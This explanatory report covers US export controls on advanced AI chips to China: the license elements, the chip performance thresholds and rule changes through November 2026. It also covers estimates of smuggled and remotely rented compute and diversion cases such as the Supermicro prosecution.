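# Gaps in AI chip export controls and how to design controls that close them

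## How AI chip export controls work and where they can fail to apply

An export control is a law that requires sellers to get the government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has applied such controls to the most powerful AI chips, mainly to keep them from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The controls are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of commercial goods and of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

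Chinese companies still use controlled chips. Smugglers bring some into China, subsidiaries abroad buy others, data centers in third countries rent them out over the internet, and foreign factories have made advanced chips to Chinese designs. These routes involve different parts of the rules, and anyone who wants to close one first has to find out whether it is illegal.

### Why the United States controls chips

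Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks or months, and only a few companies can make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) linked these chips to weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and high-tech surveillance in the rule that gave the chip controls most of their current form. It called the goods it had put under license "key gateway items" that Chinese organizations needed and China did not make itself.

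One company or researcher commenting on the first version of the controls objected that China's military runs mostly on older, Chinese-made chips, which US rules barely touch. BIS granted that this may hold for some weapons, but answered that hypersonic missiles, and the supercomputers used to design weapons, do depend on advanced chips. That answer covers military computing. It does not by itself explain why a Chinese shopping or search company should need a license too. For that BIS relied on China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian technology is meant to serve the armed forces, and which makes it hard for an exporter to pick out the sales that will stay civilian. By the time of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim final rule of November 19, 2026, the agency's list of dangers had grown to include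 cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. (That rule speaks of "Super Intelligence" where earlier ones have "artificial intelligence". An executive order changed the word, and the chips are the same.)

### The six elements of a control

An exporter needs a license when all the conditions of a license requirement hold. If one fails, that requirement does not apply, though another might. The conditions can concern the item, its destination, the parties to the deal, the end use, the act by which the item moves, and what the exporter knows, but few requirements use all six.

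BIS describes controlled items in numbered entries on the Commerce Control List. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090. Nine other entries cover goods such as servers with encryption functions if they reach the same performance. Commenters asked BIS to exempt computers that hold just one controlled chip. BIS refused because exporters could then have avoided the chip entry by building chips into larger machines.

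BIS sorts destination countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. BIS lists Macau separately but treats it the same way. Groups D:1 and D:4 contain countries of concern for national security or missile technology, including several in the Middle East and Central Asia. Sending advanced AI chips to most of these countries has required a license since November 2023.

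Whether an export needs a license also depends on the parties involved. Since November 2023, an advanced AI chip has needed a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the chip is going to a warehouse in Singapore. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that the US government considers a threat to its security or foreign policy. Exports to them need a license, which can extend to every item under the EAR, including ordinary commercial goods. But a listing generally applies only to the named organization. JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* describes this "legally distinct" standard, under which a separately incorporated subsidiary of a listed company is not itself listed. In September 2025, BIS issued an Affiliates Rule to cover companies at least half owned by listed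 parties, then suspended it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027. The suspension matters mainly for items below the AI chip limits, because the headquarters requirement already covers advanced AI chips sold to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

An end-use control depends on what the item will be used for. BIS has long required licenses for certain military uses and, since 2022, for use in supercomputers in China. A chip too weak to need a license on its own can therefore need one if it will go into such a supercomputer.

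How the controls apply also depends on the type of transaction. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, gives the government power over exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes of user or use inside one foreign country. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an application to export an Nvidia H200 chip from the United States to China can get a more favorable review than one to reexport the same chip there from a third country.

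The last element is the exporter's knowledge. A shipment of advanced chips to Shanghai needs a license whatever the exporter believed, but controls on end uses and hidden buyers usually apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of that use or buyer. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, which BIS can infer from a seller's deliberate avoidance of the facts. BIS also publishes "red flags", circumstances that should make a seller ask questions before shipping, so that sellers have a harder time claiming ignorance. It added five of these in 2023.

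These controls are more complicated than a ban on trade with one country. Commenters complained that only a handful of specialists could follow the 2022 rule and that cautious firms would give up lawful sales. BIS replied that narrow controls tend to be more complex than broad ones and that it had chosen them to spare civilian trade. Narrow controls also depend on more conditions, any of which can fail to match a given transaction.

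### How the rules measure a chip

The chip entry rests on two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) measures speed:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a neural network requires. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Manufacturers already count them that way in their data sheets, so TPP is the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second times the length, in bits, of the numbers processed. If a chip handles several lengths, the highest result counts. The calculation uses the "dense" speed. Nvidia's headline figures often assume sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the nominal speed, so those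 figures must be halved first.

Performance density relates that speed to the size of the chip:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area includes logic dies made with three-dimensional transistors, roughly the 16-nanometer generation and later, and excludes the memory stacked beside them.

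Nvidia's specifications list the standard server version (SXM) of the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, or half that, 1,979 trillion, without. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length of 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. The 16-bit figure without sparsity, 989.5 trillion, gives the same TPP when multiplied by 16. The newer B200 performs 9,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity and 4,500 trillion without, for a TPP of 36,000.

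| Chip | Dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Logic die area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22 |

One B200 therefore counts as about 2.3 H100s. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, and so the same TPP, even though it has more and faster memory and runs many models considerably more quickly.

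The 2023 rule sorts chips into two tiers:

| Entry | A chip falls here if it has |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a performance density of 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Both tiers exclude chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers, such as those in gaming cards, if their TPP is below 4,800.

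The density test covers small chips bought in bulk. If a manufacturer cut the H100's design into quarters, each quarter would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still be 19.4, which would put it in the stricter tier. To fall outside both tiers, a data center chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs more than 750 square millimeters of silicon, which is near the largest area a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure. Such a chip is legal to sell but expensive for its performance.

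BIS adopted this design after an earlier one failed. In 2022 a chip was controlled only if it reached both a processing threshold of 4,800 and a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second for its links to other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, which had the A100's processing speed but needed no license because its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 BIS dropped link speed from the test, explaining that chips under the old limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

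### Licenses, presumptions and exceptions

An export that requires a license can go ahead if BIS grants one. The exporter applies to BIS, which reviews the application with other departments under a stated policy. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the license unless it finds a reason not to. This policy has applied to AI chips for most D:1 and D:4 countries since 2023. Under case-by-case review, BIS starts with no presumption either way. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the license unless the applicant can overcome that presumption. This is the general policy for D:5 countries, Macau, and companies headquartered in any of them.

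License review policy affects which companies apply as well as which ones get licenses. When BIS moved H200-class exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies seldom apply when they are likely to be refused. A very strict control can therefore result in few denials.

A license exception lets an exporter ship without a license if the shipment meets fixed conditions. In 2023 BIS created one called Notified Advanced Computing for 3A090.b chips and for powerful chips not meant for data centers. A seller shipping to China under it had to notify BIS beforehand and wait up to 25 days while the agencies decided whether to object. The exception excluded military users and the strongest class of data center chip.

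### Chips made outside the United States

Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. A chip shipped from Taiwan to China never enters the United States, so the US claim to control it rests largely on the foreign direct product rule. This rule makes a foreign-made item subject to the EAR if it passes two tests. The first requires that the item be the direct product of certain US technology or software, or come from a plant in which a major piece of equipment is such a product. The second depends on where the item is going, or to whom.

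Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, and nearly every chip designer uses American software, so the first test covers almost all advanced chips. In 2022 BIS wrote two new versions of the rule, for advanced computing and for supercomputers, and expanded a third that applies to certain companies on the Entity List. The advanced computing version now covers chips bound for any country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept that worldwide scope in November 2026 while deleting most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

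However, the rule doesn't cover chips designed and made without any of the listed US technology, and Chinese factories get closer to making such chips each time they replace an American machine with a Chinese one. Legal authority over a foreign factory also doesn't give BIS the right to inspect it.

### From October 2022 to November 2026

BIS has issued most of these rules as interim final rules, which take effect first and collect comments afterwards. Its defense of this practice is that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers six months to stockpile. The main steps were these:

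- **October 2022:** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set the first license requirements for advanced AI chips, together with limits on chipmaking equipment and on the help Americans may give to Chinese chip factories.
- **October 2023:** BIS brought in TPP and performance density, lengthened the list of countries and added the headquarters requirement, all in force from November 17.
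- **April 2024:** BIS published corrections and clarifications, again under the title *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024).
- **December 2024:** With its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), BIS extended US jurisdiction over foreign-made chipmaking equipment and put high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need beside the processor, under control.
- **January 2025:** BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and a day later the *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which made chip factories check their customers' designs.
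- **May 2025:** The Commerce Department announced on May 13, as the law firm Pillsbury recounts, that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **November 2025:** The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the Affiliates Rule six weeks after publishing it.
- **January 2026:** BIS opened case-by-case review for exports of the H200 and comparable chips to China.
- **November 2026:** BIS added license requirements for data centers that serve Chinese companies remotely and for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, tightened the rules for chip factories, and formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

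The November 2026 rule is in force but still open to comment until January 19, 2027, so details may change.

### Legal gaps and enforcement gaps

Chinese companies can get access to controlled chips legally or illegally, and these are different problems.

Renting computing power was for years the clearest legal gap. BIS wrote in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud is not subject to the EAR, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026). No chip crosses a border when a customer in Beijing logs in to a machine in Malaysia, so there was no export, reexport or transfer to license. More enforcement could not have helped because renting broke no rule, so BIS had to change the rules. It did so without redefining "export", by requiring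 a license for chips going into data centers that give such customers more than 12 million TPP, the equivalent of about 758 H100s or 334 B200s. A gap in one element of the controls, such as the acts they cover, can sometimes be closed through another, such as the end use.

Smuggling is an enforcement gap. A trader who falsifies papers and sends H100s to Shenzhen is breaking rules that have existed since 2022. Another prohibition would add paperwork for honest sellers without stopping the trader. Governments can reduce smuggling by raising the chance of detection, collecting evidence that holds up in court, and setting penalties larger than the profit.

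The six elements give a checklist for finding out where a given route gets through, and which of the two problems it presents.

| Element | Question to ask | Example | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Does the product meet the limits in the control list? | The A800, with slower links than the 2022 threshold | Legal; BIS closed it in 2023 |
| Destination | Does a sale to this country need a license? | Chips sold to a Malaysian company before November 2026, then sent on to China | Legal for the sale, enforcement for the onward shipment |
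| Parties | Do the rules reach this buyer, or only its owner? | A subsidiary of an Entity List company buying goods below the AI chip limits | Legal while the Affiliates Rule is suspended |
| End use | Does the requirement depend on what the chips will do? | A data center exempt because it runs product recommendations for a Chinese retailer, later used to train large models | Legal at first, enforcement once the use changes |
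| Act | Is there an export, reexport or in-country transfer? | Renting chips over a network | Legal; BIS narrowed it in November 2026 |
| Knowledge | Could the seller have known? | A front company that orders chips from a factory and misstates what they are or whom they are for | Enforcement against the front company; the factory may have broken no rule |

The Malaysian example shows that a new rule can sometimes help with an enforcement gap. Shipping the chips onward to China was always illegal, but it happens where US authorities can't see it. Requiring a license for the original sale lets BIS examine the buyer while the seller still has the chips. The requirement also burdens every lawful buyer in Malaysia except those headquartered in the United States, whose purchases the seller only has to report.

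Since January 2025, a factory making an advanced logic chip has had to presume that the chip falls under entry 3A090.a and is meant for data centers, unless the designer has approved status or the factory can rebut the presumption in one of a few permitted ways. BIS therefore no longer has to show that the factory suspected this.

Some cases are hard to classify as gaps in the law or in enforcement because the parties dispute what the law was. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that chips for the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a license and have needed one since November 2023. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the requirement stayed in force throughout, despite the announcement that BIS would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. If so, unlicensed sales to those subsidiaries were violations, and the gap was in enforcement. A seller who had read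 the announcement more broadly would have considered the sales legal. Morrison Foerster says BIS also makes "contestable assertions" in the November 2026 rule about whether earlier data center deployments serving Chinese customers were lawful. Clear guidance is the easiest remedy in such cases, and it has to come before prosecution because a criminal conviction requires proof that the seller broke the law willfully.

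## Measuring how much computing power gets through each gap

Closing a gap can deny China at most the computing power that was getting through it. A location check on every exported chip might be worth its cost if smugglers supply a third of the AI chips in China, but not if they supply a twentieth. The sizes of the gaps also matter when choosing which to close, because a control on one route pushes some buyers onto the others.

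Only lawful sales leave a fairly complete public record. Smugglers hide their trade, and cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers. Researchers estimate the rest from court cases, customs data and tracking of factories and data centers. For smuggled and rented chips, the high end of an estimate is typically three to seven times the low end.

### Counting in H100-equivalents

Chinese companies use chips of very different strengths, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale*, both from spring 2026, instead use H100-equivalents, which they calculate by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by that of an H100. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, counts as 0.15.

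A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. This is slightly more than the 2.3 implied by the standard server version's specifications, because Nvidia rates the chip faster in its rack-sized systems. The B300, the strongest chip of the same Blackwell generation, has about the same 8-bit speed, so dividing H100-equivalents by 2.5 gives B300-equivalents.

Counting in H100-equivalents undervalues chips that are good at inference, which means running a finished model for its users. Inference often depends more on memory than on arithmetic, and the H20 is arguably better at it than the H100, according to ChinaTalk. Yet China's roughly 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents.

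### The size of each route

ChinaTalk sorts China's computing power into four sources. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, describes a December 2026 report in which the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative, counts six routes. The Center estimates that data centers in the United States provide about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips. Most of that is ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026. Licensed sales are smaller still. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that mainland China has received only about 40,000 H200s since Washington began permitting their sale in December 2025.

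The table puts the latest published figures side by side. They run to different dates in 2025 and 2026.

| Route | H100-equivalents | Range | B300-equivalents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally, 2020 to 2025 | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 184,000 | ChinaTalk |
| H200s sold under the new licenses | 40,000 | none given | 16,000 | Grunewald |
| Smuggled chips, through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | 264,000 | Epoch AI |
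| Chips of Chinese design | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 362,000 | ChinaTalk |
| Chips rented outside the United States | about 890,000 | 520,000–1.6 million | 356,000 | 87% of ChinaTalk's total for rented chips |
| Chips rented in the United States, ByteDance only | 150,000 | 25,000–500,000 | 60,000 | Center for Technology and Statecraft, in Rogelberg |

These rows add up to about 3.1 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's own total, which uses a lower figure for smuggling, is 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch AI estimates the world's stock at about 20 million, so China has access to roughly a seventh of it.

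The row for legal purchases is the most reliable because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Chinese designers also publish some sales figures, and the main uncertainty about their chips is how fast Huawei's actually run. ChinaTalk groups these chips by designer and doesn't separate those made in Chinese factories from those a foreign foundry made to a Chinese design, so estimating the size of the foundry gap requires other evidence.

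Percentages in this field are hard to compare because authors divide by different totals. Epoch AI puts its 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents at roughly a third of China's computing power, counting only chips inside China. The share falls to about a fifth if the total includes rented chips. Grunewald uses this wider total and concludes that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The rows above give 55% and ChinaTalk's figures alone give 52%, both consistent with Grunewald's estimate given the ranges.

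### Scaling up from known cases

Epoch AI made two estimates of chip smuggling, one of the chips diverted from lawful trade and one of the smuggled chips that dealers sell in China. Nearly every smuggled chip passes through both steps, so the two totals should roughly match.

For the first, Epoch AI listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists described in 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Half of that comes from a single case, in which prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. Epoch AI reduced the total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then scaled it up to include undiscovered smuggling. Its central guess is that a quarter of diverted computing power is discovered, with a range from 10% to 80% (a footnote puts the upper end at 60%).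 The guess draws partly on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. The median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Most of that range comes from the detection rate. If 10% of smuggled chips are detected, each known chip represents ten smuggled chips, and at 80% it represents 1.25. Epoch AI has some reason to assume a higher rate than researchers would for drugs, because catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments, though too late to stop them.

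The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers for that year, each selling 200 to 12,000 chips. It added about a fifth for users who import chips without a reseller. This gave a median of 700,000, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

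Both calculations use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value for each uncertain input from its assumed range, calculates a total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The middle 90% of the totals becomes the published range. Epoch AI then averaged the two sets of results, with more weight on the first, to get its estimate of 660,000. Averaging also narrowed the range, which is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. Several brokers appear in both sets of evidence, so the range should probably be somewhat wider than the published one.

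A single new case can change such an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Supermicro charges became public. Some evidence since the spring suggests less smuggling, and some suggests more. Epoch AI's list includes 111,000 H100-equivalents that had apparently gone missing from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, but Grunewald notes that Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of the chips. Grunewald also cites a report by The Information, based on two people's accounts, that one broker helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would be about half of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

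### Comparing two countries' trade records

Customs data offer a check on smuggling that doesn't depend on anyone getting caught. The exporting and importing countries both record the same trade, so an analyst can compare their totals for one product code over the same period. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz at Epoch AI, does this for servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Chinese importers have less reason than Malaysian exporters to conceal a server, because selling chips restricted by US export controls is legal within China.

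To turn the missing $3.2 billion into computing power, one needs a price. In Epoch AI's table of cases, the Supermicro servers cost $2.5 billion and held about 141,000 H100-equivalents:

$3.2 billion ÷ $2.5 billion × 141,000 ≈ 180,000 H100-equivalents

That is about a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling by all routes over the same two years. But smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If Chinese customs recorded the higher price, the same gap represents only 90,000 to 120,000.

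Such gaps also have innocent causes. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, found that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China. It explains that Taiwan records where it ships goods, while China records where they were made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan records a sale to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. Servers that need no license produce the same mismatch, so the factor of 75 is weak evidence of smuggling by itself. If China applies the same convention to Malaysia, the $3.8 billion leaves out Taiwanese-made servers that only passed through Malaysia, and includes Malaysian-made ones that arrived lawfully through Hong Kong.

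Nanos and colleagues divide the value of the Indonesian and Malaysian trade by the number of units and get an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per server, even with cheaper machines mixed in. Few servers other than AI servers cost that much. Prices jumped to this level in 2026, when the trade they trace in public statistics was worth at least $11 billion. At $400,000 for a server with eight Blackwell chips, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers containing 220,000 chips, or 550,000 H100-equivalents. This is an upper estimate for direct smuggling, since only some of the trade is direct imports into China.

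The method fails when the goods travel under the wrong code. In October 2026 Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million of AI servers falsely declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). If both the exporter and the importer do this, neither side's records will count the goods as servers. Even correctly declared AI servers can be hard to isolate, because heading 8471, the one available in Taiwan's public data, also covers cheap notebooks, according to Tom's Hardware. Records of individual shipments are more precise but capture far less. The research group C4ADS (2026) found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million and warned that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

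### Tracking chips from the factory to the data center

SemiAnalysis also counts the AI chips that leave the factories and the ones installed in data centers outside China. It finds that many more leave the factories than are installed in those data centers, and concludes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China.

A gigawatt is a unit of power, so the conversion depends on how much each chip draws. Nvidia rates an eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts and an eight-chip B200 server at about 14.3:

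- If all the chips were H100s, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 147,000 servers, with 1.2 million chips.
- If all were B200s, it would run about 105,000 servers, with 840,000 chips or 2.1 million H100-equivalents.

Grunewald's figures give the same upper end. He estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case need more than 100 megawatts. A total of 1.5 gigawatts is fifteen times 100 megawatts, and fifteen times 141,000 is 2.1 million. If SemiAnalysis included power for cooling, both ends of the range would be somewhat lower.

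This method can detect smuggling that prosecutors don't know about. But a missing chip may not have been smuggled. It may be in a warehouse, on a ship, or in a data center that the analysts haven't found, and these errors grow when the industry is building quickly. SemiAnalysis also relies on many private sources, which outsiders can't check. It believes that reexports from the United States are the largest source of chips reaching China, and a comparison of Malaysian and Chinese records would miss most of those.

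Counting data centers in China directly would avoid the problem of missing chips, but researchers can verify only some of those centers. The Federal Reserve (2026) charted national computing capacity using Epoch AI's data and labeled the Chinese figures lower bounds, citing limited coverage and the general opacity of Chinese infrastructure data.

### Estimating what Chinese companies rent

Rented chips never reach China, so customs records can't be used to count them. ChinaTalk instead estimated a range for the number of chips in each known project. The range was narrow where the number was public and wide for the largest project, a ByteDance cluster with the US company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk used tender documents and news reports to set ranges for data centers elsewhere in Asia, in Europe and in the United States, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered projects.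 A simulation using these inputs gave an estimate of 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million.

The Center for Technology and Statecraft's figures imply a similar total. If ByteDance's 60,000 Blackwells were the whole American share, and that share is 13%, then China rents about 460,000 Blackwells worldwide, or 1.15 million H100-equivalents. ByteDance accounts for most of the American share but not all of it, so the total could be up to twice as large. Both of the Center's figures are rough, and its estimates of ByteDance's rentals range from 10,000 to 200,000 chips.

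ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what percentage of their computing power serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say. The American clouds are so large that a small change in that percentage matters a great deal. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that even a modest share could be raising China's AI computing power by more than 60%. China has roughly 2 million H100-equivalents inside its borders, and 60% of that would be 1.2 million, eight times the Center's central estimate for ByteDance. King's figure shows what Chinese customers could be renting, so it doesn't contradict the Center's estimate, but no public data rule out the higher figure.

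A rented chip may also be less useful than an owned one. ChinaTalk argues that the delay in sending data between China and foreign data centers makes rented chips unsuitable for large-scale training. One of its readers disputed this with good reason, since chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data center during training. The reader considered China's restrictions on sending user data abroad a bigger obstacle.

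### How far the estimates agree

Estimates of smuggling differ less in the number of chips than in their total computing power. Through 2025, Epoch AI's median is 466,000 chips and ChinaTalk's is 378,000, a difference of 23%. In H100-equivalents, the medians are 663,000 and 452,000, a difference of 47%. Epoch AI assumed that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. They also converted the same earlier estimate differently. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk counted each as one H100, while Epoch AI allowed for older A100s among them and converted the total to 103,000 H100-equivalents.

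This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk built on the think tank's model, Epoch AI took its method for counting dealers from that model, and Grunewald was one of the model's two authors. An error in the assumed number of dealers would affect all of their estimates.

SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1.5 gigawatts is a more useful comparison because it rests on different data. It equals 1.2 to 2.1 million H100-equivalents, two or three times Epoch AI's 660,000, but it runs to late 2026, while Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025. Adding the 550,000 that the 2026 trade statistics could represent brings Epoch AI's figure to about 1.2 million, the low end of SemiAnalysis's range. The two estimates are therefore compatible if smuggling in 2026 was at least as heavy as in 2025.

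Two other estimates serve as checks on the wider totals. Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, worked out how much computing power China would need to train and run its models, and his result nearly matched the 2.8 million from the count of chips. The two writers compared notes only after finishing. Separately, a reader cited a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that puts the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) That equals 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations, but only 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit operations. ChinaTalk's count gives 1.8 million for the chips inside China.

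The studies also define smuggling differently. Epoch AI counts only chips physically moved into China. ChinaTalk's figure for remote access includes clusters that Chinese companies built abroad. Some of these clusters may contain chips exported without the license required for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. No study would count those chips as smuggled, so estimates of smuggling do not cover every kind of violation.

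### Data that would narrow the ranges

The low and high estimates differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents for smuggled chips, 1 million for chips rented outside the United States, and half a million for Chinese-designed chips. For legal purchases, they differ by less than 200,000. Better data on smuggled and rented chips would therefore reduce the uncertainty most.

The detection rate is the most valuable number for measuring smuggling. Investigators now follow tips, so they can't tell from their results how much they miss. If inspectors instead picked past shipments at random and counted the chips at the declared address, they could estimate diversion from the missing share without assuming a detection rate. A customs code for AI servers alone, recording quantities as well as values, would similarly improve trade comparisons, at least for honestly declared goods.

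Cloud companies already have the data on renting in their customer accounts. ChinaTalk recommends a know-your-customer rule, which the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, and some way of making Nvidia report who uses its chips in Southeast Asian data centers. The government has begun to gather some of this data itself. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips overseas. License applications under the November 2026 rule should add figures for the larger foreign data centers, but they won't cover data centers in the United States, where the rule doesn't apply.

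## Chips shipped through third countries

A smuggled chip usually leaves its manufacturer in what looks like an ordinary sale to a company in a third country, such as Malaysia, with a local address on the invoice. The buyer or a broker then sends the chip on to China. Export officials call this diversion, or transshipment when the goods only pass through the third country. Sending the chip on to China requires a US license, which the smugglers never obtain, but by then the chip is already abroad and the seller has been paid.

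### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Supermicro, a California company that builds servers that use Nvidia chips. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang ran sales from the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan, and delivered them to a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors do not name. That company had signed papers saying it would use the servers itself. Instead, it had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

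The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That is about 29,000 H100-equivalents at the ratio of chips to dollars in Epoch AI's table of cases. The March announcement gives no figure for how much of the remaining $2 billion reached China, so $2.5 billion is best read as an upper limit on what went there through the company.

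Supermicro's compliance team had to approve these sales. According to the indictment, the defendants deceived the team with false records and later with thousands of dummy servers set out for its auditors. If the buyer was in a country without a license requirement, no government official had to approve the sale, so the only check before shipment was by Supermicro, where two of the accused worked.

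Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October and will be sentenced in September 2027, according to Constantin (2026), *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a defendant, Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says the group diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, and its customers. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial, while Chang and Shao are fugitives, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed or Supermicro, which blames "three rogue individuals".

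### Small shipments in trade and procurement records

Court cases mostly reveal schemes that grew large enough to attract investigators. In *Covert Compute*, a study for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) searched Southeast Asian trade data, Chinese government records and company registers for smaller ones. The trade data showed 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, while the Supermicro defendants allegedly moved 38 times as much in three weeks. The average shipment was worth $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-chip server of the H100 generation.

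Earlier work by C4ADS with the *New York Times* found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan, with restricted Nvidia chips named in the shipping records. Its export records listed similar hardware. Analysts can find such shipments only when the records name the chip, so the 50 shipments are better evidence of the routes used than of how much hardware was shipped.

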